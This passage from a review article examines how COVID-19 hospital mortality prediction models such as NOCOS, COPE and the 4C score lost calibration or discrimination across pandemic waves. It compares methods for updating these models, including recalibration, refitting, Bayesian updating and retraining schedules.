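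Three studies each tested models within a single region. *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics* (Sabzevari, Marateb and colleagues, 2026) used age, sex, oxygenation, other diseases and two blood tests to predict death in hospital within 45 days at Bellvitge University Hospital in Barcelona. *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* (Castro, McCoy and Perlis, 2021) covered six Massachusetts hospitals. *Development and validation of a dynamic 48-hour in-hospital mortality risk stratification* (Wiegand, Cowan and colleagues, 2022), set in Cambridge, England, recalculated each patient's risk of dying in the next 48 hours every day.

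The largest retest was of the 4C score, in 76,588 British patients (Knight, Gupta and colleagues, 2021, *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19*). The shortest gap between training and testing was in Erzurum, Türkiye, where Çelik and Gülcü (2026, *Admission Laboratory-Based Prediction of Six-Month Mortality After COVID-19 Hospitalization*) tested a model on the last 30% of patients admitted in March–November 2020.

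The table gives results for later patients, except that where two values appear, the first comes from the earlier patients. A negative calibration intercept means the model predicts too many deaths.

| Model | Test patients | Outcome | Deaths in the test | Mortality, earlier → later | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOCOS in New York | Sep–Dec 2020 | 28-day death or hospice | 216 of 2,137 | 21.0% → 10.1% | 0.77 | Intercept −0.50, slope 1.33 |
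| COPE in the Netherlands | Sep–Dec 2020 | 28-day death or hospice | 326 of 3,252 | 10.8% → 10.0% | 0.82 | Intercept −0.05, slope 0.98 |
| van Raaij and colleagues, second wave | Sep–Dec 2020 | Death in hospital | Not given | 46% → 36% (frail patients) | 0.80 → 0.76 | Slope 0.81 |
| Same model, third wave | Sep–Dec 2021 | Death in hospital | Not given | 46% → 30% (frail patients) | 0.80 → 0.77 | Slope 0.85 |
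| Same model, fourth wave | Feb–Apr 2022 | Death in hospital | Not given | 46% → 25% (frail patients) | 0.80 → 0.59 | Slope 0.35 |
| Sabzevari and colleagues, fitted to wave 1 | Dec 2020–Feb 2021 | 45-day death in hospital | 71 of 366 | 20.1% → 19.4% | 0.78 | O:E 0.76, slope 0.80 |
| Castro and colleagues | Jun 2020–Jan 2021 | Death in hospital | 167 of 2,892 | 11.1% → 5.8% | 0.85 → 0.83 | PPV 0.46 → 0.22 |
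| Wiegand and colleagues | Sep 2020–Mar 2021 | Death in the next 48 hours | 253 of 12,981 daily predictions | 1.7% → 1.9% per prediction | 0.90 → 0.86 | Intercept 0.35, slope 0.90 |
| Mamandipoor and colleagues | Dec 2020–Apr 2021 | Death in intensive care | About 390 of 715 | 41% → 55% | 0.83 | No O:E or intercept |
| Knight and colleagues, 4C score | Aug 2020–Feb 2021 | Death in hospital | 18,211 of 72,481 | 30% → 25% | 0.78 | Intercept 0.12, slope 1.09 |
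| Çelik and Gülcü | Oct–Nov 2020 | Six-month death | 96 of 468 | 27% → 21% | 0.91 | Intercept −0.09, slope 0.89 |

### Where ranking held and predicted risks were too high

NOCOS had an AUROC of 0.77 in New York's second wave, but it predicted that about 15.3% of patients would die and only 10.1% did, an observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of 0.66. It overpredicted even though it included the date of admission, which was fixed at the end of the first wave so that predictions would reflect that summer's lower mortality.

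The same method worked in the Netherlands, where a model fitted only to March 2020 would have predicted 17.1% mortality in the second wave, when 10.0% of patients died. Fitting it to the whole first wave lowered the prediction to 12.3%, and adding the admission date lowered it to about 10.5%. In New York, the corresponding predictions were 17.3%, 17.3% and 15.3%. The researchers suggest that the effects of the first wave lasted longer in New York because the epidemic there was more intense.

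In Barcelona, the death rate showed no sign of a problem. Sabzevari and colleagues tested two versions of their model. They fitted one to patients from all three waves and the other to wave 1 patients only, as a hospital would have had to do at the time.

| | Wave 1, Mar–Sep 2020 | Wave 2, Oct–early Dec 2020 | Wave 3, Dec 2020–Feb 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths / patients | 215 / 1,071 | 38 / 181 | 71 / 366 |
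| Observed mortality | 20.1% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| AUROC, fitted to all waves | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.789 |
| O:E, fitted to all waves | 1.11 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| AUROC, fitted to wave 1 | – | 0.826 | 0.782 |
| O:E, fitted to wave 1 | – | 0.86 | 0.76 |

About 20% of patients died in every wave, but the average risk predicted by the all-wave model rose from 18.1% to 23.5% because later patients had worse values on the six inputs. Patients with similar values were therefore more likely to survive in later waves, although the sicker patient mix kept overall mortality from falling. Steroid use rose from 46% to 91% of patients over the same period, but the data are not enough to determine how much of the improvement came from steroids.

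The all-wave model's overall O:E of 1.01 also understates the error, because too few predicted deaths in wave 1 offset too many in later waves. The wave-1 model predicted about 93 deaths in wave 3, 22 more than occurred, which is more than chance can easily explain. Adding the wave 2 patients to the training data raised the wave 3 O:E only from 0.76 to 0.78.

Sabzevari and colleagues found no significant difference in AUROC between waves in Barcelona, but this does not establish that ranking was stable. The intervals around the wave 1 and wave 3 figures are consistent with anything from a small gain to a loss of about 0.11.

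Castro and colleagues measured calibration only indirectly, by tracking deaths among patients whose predicted risk would have put them in the top 20% of the training data. Of these patients, 46% died in the original test and 22% in the later one. The 46% figure is hard to reconcile with their results for men and women, which together imply about 38%, but the drop is large either way.

The subgroup figures also show why the PPV fell. The cut-off flagged about 63% of those who died in the first test and 66% in the second, and about 15% of survivors in both. Mortality fell from 13.3% in the original test patients to 5.8%, which alone would lower the PPV to about 20% if the same shares of deaths and survivors were flagged. If mortality had fallen only because the later patients had lower predicted risk, far fewer of them would have crossed the cut-off. The flagged share fell only from about 22%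 to 17%, so most of the decline in mortality came from better survival at the same predicted risk. The model was therefore miscalibrated for the later patients, even though its AUROC barely changed.

The AUROC was stable at 0.83 overall, but it rose from 0.76 to 0.81 among patients aged 70 and over and fell from 0.83 to 0.70 among those aged 50 to 69. The 50 to 69 group had only 27 deaths in the later test, so part of its fall may be chance. There were seven deaths among patients under 50, too few to judge the model in that group.

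### Where calibration held or failed the other way

The 4C score and COPE in the Netherlands are the clearest examples of models that stayed well calibrated. Knight and colleagues concluded that the 4C score needed no recalibration in Britain's second wave. This may be partly because they took the risk for each score from patients recruited after 20 May 2020, when mortality had already begun to fall. The headline mortality of 17.4% in their report leaves out patients who died after intensive care or ventilatory support. Including them raises mortality to 25%, much closer to the first-wave figure.

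In Cambridge the model predicted too few deaths. An intercept of 0.35 means that the odds of dying within 48 hours were about 1.4 times the predicted odds. Mortality per patient fell from 21% to about 12%, but the death rate per prediction rose slightly. This is because the model makes a new prediction for every day in hospital, and patients went home sooner in the second wave, which removed many low-risk days. Later patients also arrived with better oxygen levels and less inflammation, so the model lowered their predicted risk too far.

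The Cambridge AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.86, mostly because the 0.90 was measured on the patients used to fit the model. Cross-validation, which predicts each patient's outcome with a model fitted without them, gave 0.87. However, the area under the precision–recall curve halved, from 0.31 to 0.15, although deaths were no rarer per prediction. Overfitting to the 473 training patients probably accounts for part of the drop, but the model may also have become worse at picking out the few patients at highest risk.

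Mortality rose in the intensive-care study, whereas it had fallen in New York. Mamandipoor and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.83 for death in intensive care and 0.77 for death within 30 days, and describe the models as well calibrated. Both the AUROCs and the calibration claim need qualification. The inputs include ventilation, drugs to support blood pressure and tracheostomy, along with the period of the stay in which each began. A patient who has a tracheostomy in the second week must have survived the first, so these inputs partly reveal the outcome. A model limited to admission data might have ranked patients less well.

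The intervals, such as 0.77 to 0.77, are also far too narrow. They seem to describe variation between repeated runs. With 715 patients, chance error alone would give an interval of about 0.74 to 0.80. The study assessed calibration with plots and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, so it reflects ranking as well as calibration. Without a comparison of predicted and observed deaths, it is unclear whether the model predicted the rise from 41% to 55%.

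### The fourth Dutch wave

Ranking worsened most in COVID-OLD. The AUROC was 0.03 to 0.04 below its first-wave value in the second and third waves, then dropped to 0.59 (interval 0.48 to 0.70) in the fourth.

*Preparing for future pandemics* (van Raaij, Noordam and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same cohort, reports that the number of patients with a recorded frailty score fell from 1,154 in the first wave to 734 in the second, 309 in the third and 165 in the fourth. The number of participating hospitals fell from 19 to 4. The death rates by frailty imply roughly 30 deaths in the fourth wave.

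The small sample makes the size of the drop uncertain, but it does not explain the drop itself. If the true AUROC were still 0.77, a test with 30 deaths would have a standard error of about 0.05, and the measured value would be more than three standard errors below that. The plausible range for the AUROC runs from no ability to rank patients up to 0.70.

The change in patient mix could also have lowered the AUROC by itself, since 74% of patients were frail or pre-frail by the fourth wave, compared with 55% in the first. The study's abstract gives no case-mix-corrected AUROC. If only the mix had changed, though, the calibration slope would have stayed near 1. It fell to 0.35 (interval −0.05 to 0.72), which suggests that the inputs had become much less predictive of death.

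The model's measures of acute illness are the most likely to have lost their predictive value. Frailty was still associated with death, with 25% of frail patients dying in the fourth wave against 11% of fit ones. If the death rate of pre-frail patients lay midway between the two, ranking patients by these three groups alone would give an AUROC of about 0.60, which the full model did not exceed. About three quarters of the fourth-wave patients with known vaccination status had received at least one dose, and the model could not account for this. Some fourth-wave patients may also have been in hospital mainly for other illnesses, since the study excluded patients only if their infection was found more than a day after admission.

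The set of hospitals changed between waves, which leaves some doubt about why the prediction model failed. When van Raaij and colleagues restricted their frailty analysis to the four hospitals present in every wave, the pattern was roughly the same. A similar check of the prediction model would show whether it failed because time had passed or because these four hospitals had always differed from the other 15.

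### Time and place

The exchange between New York and the Netherlands allows a cleaner comparison, because both models met both groups of patients in the same months.

| Model | Measure | New York, second wave | Netherlands, second wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOCOS | AUROC | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| NOCOS | Calibration intercept | −0.50 | −0.39 |
| COPE | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| COPE | Calibration intercept | −0.33 | −0.05 |

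Both models had an AUROC 0.04 higher in Dutch patients, and the two models differed by only 0.01 within each location. The 0.04 difference therefore comes mainly from the patients. Without the second model for comparison, NOCOS's higher AUROC in Dutch patients could be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

For calibration, the origin of the model mattered more. NOCOS predicted too many deaths in both places because it was trained on a first wave in which 21% of patients died. By autumn the two places had almost the same mortality, so New York in the spring was the exception. COPE was still well calibrated where it was developed but predicted too many deaths in New York, possibly because recorded levels of two blood markers in its formula, C-reactive protein and lactate dehydrogenase, were higher there. The researchers suspect that New York doctors ordered these tests mainly for sicker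 patients.

NOCOS also had calibration slopes above 1 (1.33 and 1.55), so its predictions were too close together. The researchers attribute this to a fitting method that shrank the model's weights too much. The problem arose when the model was built, so the waves did not cause it.

Calibration can differ as much between places as between waves. In the British retest, the intercept of the 4C score ranged from −0.15 to 0.41 across regions of the National Health Service during the same six months. This spread of 0.56 is larger than the error of NOCOS in New York. The pooled intercept of 0.12 is reassuring for the country, but less so for a hospital in the region at 0.41, where the odds of death were 1.5 times those predicted. *Prediction modelling in older adults* reports intercepts from 0.03 to 0.78 for the same score in Dutch cohorts of older people.

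A model can also fail in a new place because its inputs are defined differently there. Sabzevari and colleagues applied their Barcelona model to 171 patients in Mexico, 12 of whom died. The AUROC was 0.97, but predicted mortality was 19.3% and observed mortality was 7.0%. The Mexican records held each patient's lowest oxygen level, which may date from days after admission, instead of the level on arrival. Using the lowest level makes patients look sicker and separates those who later deteriorated from the rest, so it could raise both the AUROC and the predicted risks. With only 12 deaths, the AUROC and observed mortality are both imprecise.

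*External validation of the 4C mortality score among COVID-19 patients* tested the score in one region of Ontario across three waves. The score's AUROC was 0.81, 0.74 and 0.76, while that of age alone was 0.78, 0.68 and 0.74. The two moved in parallel, which suggests that later patients were harder to rank by age, whatever else the score contained. The researchers suggest that early vaccination of older people may have weakened the effect of age in the third wave. The confidence intervals overlap, and the third wave had only 38 deaths.

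### How far the summary holds

During the first year of the pandemic, the models' ranking of patients by risk held up better than their calibration. In most tests that ended by early 2021, the AUROC stayed within about 0.05 of its earlier value, while calibration intercepts for death in the home region ranged from −0.50 to 0.35. One reason is that when risk falls equally for all patients, only calibration changes.

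However, the evidence does not support a general rule. Models remained calibrated in the Netherlands and Britain, and the calibration errors in Cambridge and New York were in opposite directions. A hospital could not have known from the wave alone whether to raise or lower its predicted risks. Findings that ranking held also often come from small samples, in which a real loss of 0.05 in discrimination would look like chance.

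The larger gap is that most of these tests ended before delta and before most patients had been vaccinated. Of the hospital models in the table, only the COVID-OLD model was tested in the omicron period, and it failed. That result comes from a few dozen deaths in four hospitals, so it cannot show that other models failed as badly. But the AUROC of the Seek-COVER scores had also fallen by about 0.07 by early 2023, in a far larger sample. Stable ranking in late 2020 is therefore weak evidence for stable ranking two years later.

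### What miscalibration does to a fixed threshold

Suppose a hospital sends every patient with a predicted risk of at least 15% to a ward with closer monitoring. Its prediction model has the same calibration intercept as NOCOS in New York, −0.50, and a slope of 1. The true odds are then e^−0.50, or 0.61, times the predicted odds. The table covers 1,000 hypothetical patients.

| Patients | Predicted risk | True risk | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Sent to the monitored ward | True risk at least 15% |
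|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 3.1% | 25 | 15.5 | No | No |
| 200 | 10% | 6.3% | 20 | 12.6 | No | No |
| 200 | 20% | 13.2% | 40 | 26.3 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 40% | 28.8% | 40 | 28.8 | Yes | Yes |

The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio is 83/125, or 0.66. The hospital fills 300 monitored beds when it should fill 100 under its rule. To apply the rule as intended, staff would have to raise the cut-off to a predicted risk of about 22.5%.

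Whether those 200 extra beds do harm depends on the value of monitoring. Net benefit puts this on a scale. For a threshold t and N patients,

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

where TP is the number of flagged patients who die and FP the number of flagged patients who survive. A threshold of 15% implies that one death among the monitored patients justifies up to 5.7 beds for survivors. Here the net benefit is 0.012 with the miscalibrated model and 0.016 after correction, a loss equivalent to missing about four deaths per 1,000 patients.

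When a model underpredicts risk, some patients whose true risk qualifies them for a monitored bed don't get one. With a calibration intercept of 0.35, as in Cambridge, a patient with a predicted risk of 12% has a true risk of 16% and stays on the ordinary ward. If the hospital instead gives its 100 monitored beds to the 100 patients with the highest predictions, neither overprediction nor underprediction of this kind changes who gets one.

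The exchange study shows the same effect in real patients. In New York, COPE had a negative net benefit at thresholds above 35%, so using it at those thresholds would have been worse than flagging nobody. Correcting the intercept and slope clearly improved the net benefit of both mortality models in New York but made little difference in the Netherlands, where COPE was already well calibrated.

Points scores have the same problem, because a cut-off in points corresponds to a level of predicted risk. In Ontario in 2020–21, 6.2% of patients with a 4C score of 8 or less died in hospital. In New Zealand in 2022, where 90% of people over 12 had received two vaccine doses before omicron spread, *Evaluation of risk prediction scores for adults hospitalized with COVID-19* reports a 0.9% probability of death for patients scoring below 8, who made up 55% of the total. In Britain in 2020, the risk was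 that low only for patients scoring 3 or less. A New Zealand hospital that kept the British cut-off for care at home would have admitted many people whose risk was as low as that of the patients it sent home.

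## Updating models as waves pass

A hospital with a miscalibrated model can move its cut-offs, but the risks the model displays will still be wrong. Updating the model corrects those risks. Methods range from changing one number to rebuilding the model.

### Five ways to update a model

Let p be the risk of death that the old model predicts and p′ the updated risk. The lightest method, intercept-only recalibration, adds the same amount to every patient's log odds:

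log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + log(p / (1 − p))

The analyst chooses a so that the updated risks of recent patients add up to the number who died. Logistic recalibration also multiplies the old log odds by a slope b:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death for each of 800 patients and a 40% risk for each of another 200. That makes 160 predicted deaths, but only 100 occur, 56 in the first group and 44 in the second. Intercept-only recalibration sets a to −0.6 and lowers the two predicted risks to 5.8% and 27%. The predicted total is now right, but the risk is too low for the first group, where 7% died, and too high for the second, where 22% died. Logistic recalibration, with a = −0.97 and b = 0.74, matches the death rates in both groups.

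Refitting discards the old weights and estimates new ones for the same predictors:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = α′ + β′₁x₁ + β′₂x₂ + … + β′ₖxₖ

Reselecting predictors goes a step further. The analyst returns to the full list of candidate measurements and uses the recent data to choose which ones to include in the formula.

Continuous Bayesian updating keeps the old weights as a starting point and moves them toward the new data. Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, give the starting distribution for the weights in period u as

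βᵤ ~ N(β̂ᵤ₋₁, Σ̂ᵤ₋₁ / ξ)

Here β̂ᵤ₋₁ holds the previous weights, Σ̂ᵤ₋₁ describes their uncertainty, and ξ is a "forgetting factor" of at most 1. A smaller ξ makes the old weights less certain, so new data move them more. For a single weight, the result is roughly an average:

β′ = (ξβ_old / s_old² + β_new / s_new²) / (ξ / s_old² + 1 / s_new²)

where β_new is the estimate from the recent patients alone and the s's are standard errors. If the old weight is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1, the recent patients suggest 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2, and ξ is 0.9, the updated weight is 0.71. With ξ at 0.9 and equally informative batches of data, each older batch counts for 90% of the next, so the model's memory amounts to about ten batches.

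| Method | Numbers to estimate for a model with six predictors | Can it change how patients rank? |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept-only recalibration | 1 | No |
| Logistic recalibration | 2 | No, if b is above 0 |
| Refitting | 7 | Yes |
| Reselecting predictors | 7, after a search through all candidates | Yes |
| Bayesian updating | 7, starting from the old values | Yes |

More numbers to estimate means that the analyst needs more deaths.

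### The Northwell algorithm

Levy and colleagues compared these methods using two years of admissions at Northwell Health. They fitted a version of NOCOS, a logistic regression and boosted trees, each with six predictors, to 7,346 patients admitted to 11 hospitals between 2 March and 23 April 2020. They first tested the models on 1,889 patients from a twelfth hospital in the same weeks. They then used the remaining 25,677 of the 34,912 patients, admitted to all 12 hospitals up to 3 April 2022, to simulate new arrivals.

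The replay repeats these steps:

1. The program takes a window of 2,000 consecutive patients and calculates the current model's ICI and AUROC on them.
2. If the ICI exceeds 0.03, the program updates the model using those 2,000 patients.
3. The updated model applies only to patients who arrive after the 28-day follow-up has ended, because a hospital would not have the outcomes sooner.
4. The window moves forward by 500 patients.

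At each step, the program also stores the predictions for the 500 newest patients. The researchers calculated the overall results from all the stored predictions. A version without the wait in step 3 gave results that were too optimistic.

The unchanged NOCOS model needed correction from the start, since its ICI at the twelfth hospital was 0.047, above the threshold for an update. On the later patients, its AUROC was 0.758 and its ICI was 0.119. That is an average error of 11.9 percentage points, larger than these patients' death rate of 10.9%. If nearly all the errors were overestimates, the average predicted risk was about 23%, the same as the death rate in the first wave.

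| Method | ICI, NOCOS | ICI, logistic regression | ICI, boosted trees | AUROC, NOCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.109 | 0.758 |
| Intercept only | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.753 |
| Logistic recalibration | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.755 |
| Refitting | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.749 |
| Reselecting predictors | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.758 |
| Bayesian updating | – | 0.024 | – | – |

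Levy and colleagues chose logistic recalibration to update NOCOS. The static models had a negative net benefit over a wide range of thresholds, so a hospital acting on them at those thresholds would have done better to flag nobody. After updating, the net benefit was positive over a wide range of thresholds.

The AUROC of NOCOS fell slightly with recalibration, from 0.758 to 0.755. Recalibration cannot change the order of patients scored by the same version of a model, but the overall AUROC also compares patients scored by different versions, so it can fall if the corrections lag behind changes in mortality. The difference is too small to matter. The study's confidence intervals, about ±0.004, are too narrow because they come from five copies of the data with different estimates for missing values. With 2,801 deaths, chance alone gives about ±0.011.

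The static model's score on a second ranking measure, the area under the precision–recall curve for survival, rose from 0.912 at the twelfth hospital to 0.945 among later patients. This rise is misleading because more of the later patients survived. That alone would have raised the score of a model that ranked patients at random from 0.778 to 0.891.

The study has two further weaknesses. First, the researchers chose the window size and the 0.03 threshold by replaying the data up to 15 November 2021, so they tuned these rules on most of the test period. The omicron months are a fairer test, and the updated models had similar accuracy there. Second, the overall ICI is a single figure for two years, which can hide changes over time, although the researchers also plotted the results for each window.

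### What the success of the intercept suggests

Updating only the intercept removed 0.098 of the 0.119 error in NOCOS, compared with 0.105 for the best method. For boosted trees, no more complex method did better than updating the intercept alone.

An analyst would expect this if the odds of death fell by a similar factor for most patients while the predictors kept roughly the same weights. That pattern is a simple form of concept shift rather than a change in patient mix alone. In the Barcelona data, Sabzevari and colleagues similarly found that calibration intercepts differed significantly between the first three waves (p = 0.016), while the slopes did not differ significantly (p = 0.589).

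Better treatment, immunity and more incidental cases can all lower the intercept, so the result doesn't identify the cause. It also doesn't show that risk fell equally for everyone, because the ICI is an average dominated by the many low-risk patients and could miss an error among the frail. The candidate predictors did not include vaccination, so even refitting could not separate vaccinated patients from the rest.

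More extensive updating methods also reduced performance in some cases. Reselecting predictors lowered the AUROC of the boosted trees from 0.762 to 0.736. At the average death rate, a window of 2,000 patients contains only about 220 deaths, a small number for choosing among about 40 measurements.

### Days in a surge, months in a lull

A window with a fixed number of patients covers very different lengths of time. The table uses Northwell's admissions and assumes a steady rate within each period.

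| Period | Patients | Patients per day | Time for 2,000 patients | Time for 500 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First surge, 2 March–23 April 2020 | 9,235 | 178 | 11 days | 3 days |
| Delta, 15 June–15 December 2021 | 3,475 | 19 | 105 days | 26 days |
| Omicron, 15 December 2021–3 April 2022 | 6,428 | 59 | 34 days | 8 days |

In a surge the window fills quickly, so the main delay is the 28-day wait for outcomes. At the rate of the first surge, about 5,000 patients would arrive before the first of them had a complete outcome. A smaller window would barely help, and the hospital would need a faster signal, such as deaths within seven days.

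If the update window fills during a lull, a model may not adapt to a short wave until that wave is ending. Suppose a hospital system with these admission rates updated its model on 15 December 2021, as omicron took over. The newest patients with complete outcomes would date from 17 November and the oldest from early August, so the update would be based on delta patients. Omicron patients would not make up half of the window until late January 2022, after the national peak.

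These figures combine 12 hospitals. Each hospital had on average about 2,140 of the later patients over almost two years, enough to fill one window of 2,000. Admissions are now lower. An area of 1.8 million people had an estimated 36 admissions a week at the latest winter peak, and at that rate it would take more than a year to reach 2,000 patients.

A smaller hospital could use a shorter window if it updated only the intercept, but the estimate would be less certain. Its standard error is roughly

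SE(a) ≈ 1 / √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

When a model's intercept is re-estimated on 2,000 patients with a death rate of 10.9%, its standard error is at least 0.07, so chance could make the corrected odds about 15% too high or too low. With 200 patients the standard error is at least 0.23, and the odds could be wrong by a factor of 1.6. A correction based on 200 patients is still worthwhile after a change as large as the one at Northwell, where the odds of death fell by more than half, but it would do more harm than good after a small change.

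### When the last quarter is a poor guide

Every updating method assumes that the next patients will resemble recent ones. Tanner and colleagues tested this assumption on the records of one million adults in UK general practices, not all of them infected. Their model predicted the risk of catching COVID-19 and dying of it within 70 days. They fitted it to data up to April 2020, then updated it every three months and tested each version on the following three months. The table shows the calibration intercepts, which are negative when a model predicts too many deaths.

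| Updated on | Tested on | No update | Intercept only | Refitting | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2020 | August–October 2020 | −2.12 | −0.79 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| August–October 2020 | November 2020–January 2021 | 0.56 | 3.16 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| November 2020–January 2021 | February–April 2021 | −0.49 | −0.66 | −1.10 | −1.12 |

The value of 3.16 means the odds of death in the winter wave were more than 20 times those predicted by the model recalibrated on the quiet months before it. Refitting and Bayesian updating did far better because they could add a new predictor, the regional COVID-19 case rate. In the last period, the unchanged model was the best calibrated, and the refitted and Bayesian versions predicted about three times the correct odds. The vaccination campaign that winter is a likely reason.

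Hospital models are less exposed to this problem because all their patients are already infected, but a model updated in a lull can still have the wrong baseline when the next wave arrives.

In the team's simulations, which covered steadier changes, quarterly updates generally gave better calibration than a single update. When the researchers introduced a new treatment, intercept-only recalibration left a clear error, while the Bayesian method learned the treatment's effect. Refitting often failed for lack of data. In the hardest scenario, a new treatment combined with a rare illness, refitting was possible in only 5% to 32% of the simulated datasets with new patients each month. When nothing changed, updating made calibration slightly worse. The Bayesian method was also slow, taking 12 to 24 hours for one update on the million records.

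### Rebuilding a model for omicron

A hospital system can also build new models from recent patients' data. Researchers did this for the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides health care to US veterans, using 198,174 patients who first tested positive between March 2022 and March 2023. Of these, 79% were vaccinated and 2,444 (1.2%) died within 30 days. The models combine up to ten algorithms and use 84 predictors, including vaccination and outpatient antiviral drugs.

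In patients from VHA facilities not used for training, the model for death had an AUROC of 0.91, and a 19-predictor version reached 0.89. The VACO Index, a score built on VHA patients early in the pandemic, still had an AUROC above 0.80, but its calibration intercept was −2.1, meaning its predicted odds of death were about eight times too high.

That comparison overstates the case for rebuilding, because a new intercept alone could correct most of the VACO Index's error. The Care Assessment Needs score, a general VHA score for the risk of hospitalization or death that is not specific to COVID-19, is a better comparison. After recalibration, it was almost perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC was lower than the new model's, but it placed 7% more patients, on balance, in the correct risk group for death.

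Rebuilding is most useful when the old model lacks an important new input, such as vaccination. It also requires enough deaths to fit a new model. The VHA had 2,444, while most single hospitals had a few dozen a year by then. The test patients came from other facilities but from the same 13 months, so the results do not show how long the new models stay accurate.

### Inputs that keep their meaning

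Another approach is to build a model that needs fewer updates. *Learning Clinical Concepts for Predicting Risk of Progression to Severe COVID-19* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) predicted severe COVID-19, meaning ventilation, intensive care or death, in 31,336 people with a first positive test. The records came from the same Pennsylvania provider as those in the EMDOT study.

Raw records contain many stand-ins for a patient's condition, such as a particular drug or a bag of saline, and these change with hospital habits. The team asked clinicians which conditions mattered and arrived at 21 concepts, including old age, diabetes and shortness of breath. A recorded diagnosis shows that a patient has diabetes, but a missing one does not show the opposite. For each concept, a small model therefore estimates from the rest of the record how likely the diagnosis is to appear, and then corrects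 for missing diagnoses:

P(diabetes | record) = P(diabetes code | record) / δ

Here δ is the share of people with diabetes who have the code. If δ is 0.4 and a person's estimated chance of having the code, based on their record, is 20%, their probability of diabetes is 50%. The final model uses these probabilities as its inputs.

The researchers trained models on data up to the end of each three-month season and tested them on later seasons. The table shows the C-index, another name for the C-statistic.

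| Trained up to the end of | Tested on | All 139 features available | Concepts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | Spring 2020 | 0.842 | 0.797 |
| Spring 2020 | Winter 2021–22 | 0.845 | 0.904 |
| Summer 2020 | Winter 2021–22 | 0.711 | 0.904 |
| Fall 2020 | Winter 2021–22 | 0.907 | 0.909 |
| Fall 2021 | Winter 2021–22 | 0.911 | 0.914 |

With a time-agnostic split, the concept models scored lower, at 0.858 against 0.872, but they were much steadier over time. In the last winter, every concept model scored between 0.904 and 0.914 regardless of when it was trained, so 18 months of retraining added only about 0.01.

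Model aging does not fully explain the weaker results of the other models, because the one trained up to summer 2020 scored only 0.713 in its own season. The method kept about ten of the 139 features each time, and the selection seems to have been poor in some seasons. Concepts may mainly protect against this instability in feature selection.

Some of the steadiness also comes from how easy it is to separate inpatients from other patients. Being an inpatient was by far the strongest concept, and most severe outcomes were intensive care admissions. Among inpatients alone, the concept model's C-index was 0.699. Inpatient status is also a less durable concept than old age or diabetes, because what it means depends on testing policy. The study did not report calibration by season, and calibration is where hospital models most often failed.

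### Training for shifts that have not happened yet

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, try to prepare a model for future change. Their method, ADAPT, fits a separate model to each past year and to the current one. It then forms weighted mixtures of these models and keeps those that still predict current patients reasonably well. Finally, it chooses the weights β that do best in the worst of the remaining scenarios:

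minimize over β the largest loss over all plausible mixtures

The team tested ADAPT on suicide attempts among mental health patients in Boston between 2005 and 2021. They measured aging by how far a fresh model's AUROC exceeded 0.5 and what percentage of that margin an older model had lost. After two years, ADAPT had lost 2.6% and a model trained on all past data had lost 5.1%. After eight years, the losses were 7.7% and 12.1%.

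Mixing has a basic limit for COVID-19, because each weight in the mixture must lie between its lowest and highest past values. In autumn 2020 a hospital had one or two waves to mix, and none of them included vaccinated patients or a death rate as low as omicron's. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a new pandemic would require additional strategies. They also tested only how well ADAPT ranked patients, on data with 20 controls for every suicide attempt, so their results don't show whether its predicted risks are calibrated. ADAPT could become more useful for COVID-19 now that records cover several years, but nobody has shown this.

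### How often to retrain

Recent evidence on timing comes from studies in emergency departments in Perth, Australia. They predict hospital admission, not deaths among COVID-19 patients.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, replayed five years of visits to a children's hospital, 409,307 in all. They measured calibration by the daily bed error, the gap between the sum of the day's predicted probabilities and the number of children admitted.

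| Retraining | AUROC | Average daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| Quarterly | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Half-yearly | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Monthly retraining was about as good as weekly retraining and took a quarter of the computing. Schedules less frequent than monthly had clearly larger bed errors but almost the same AUROC. By 2024, the model that was never retrained had a bed error of 10.6.

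A second study by the same team, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), covered 589,310 visits to a hospital for adults and children. Quarterly and half-yearly retraining both reduced the bed error from 7.4 to between 4.0 and 4.5, with no clear difference between them. All versions performed worst in early 2022, during Western Australia's first large COVID-19 wave. Each retraining used all earlier visits, so by then a new quarter made up only about 4% of the data, too little to shift the baseline quickly.

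A COVID-19 mortality model cannot simply copy the monthly schedule used at the children's hospital. That hospital admitted about 38 patients a day, or about 1,100 a month, and had each outcome within hours. Northwell's 12 hospitals together had 337 deaths in six months of delta, each confirmed with a 28-day delay. The number of new deaths is therefore a better guide to when to update than the calendar. For one hospital, this favors checking the model often, changing the intercept rarely and refitting even more rarely. A trigger such as Northwell's 0.03 threshold also avoids needless changes in stable periods, although the Perth researchers still suggest a minimum schedule alongside any trigger.

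### What automatic updating costs and risks

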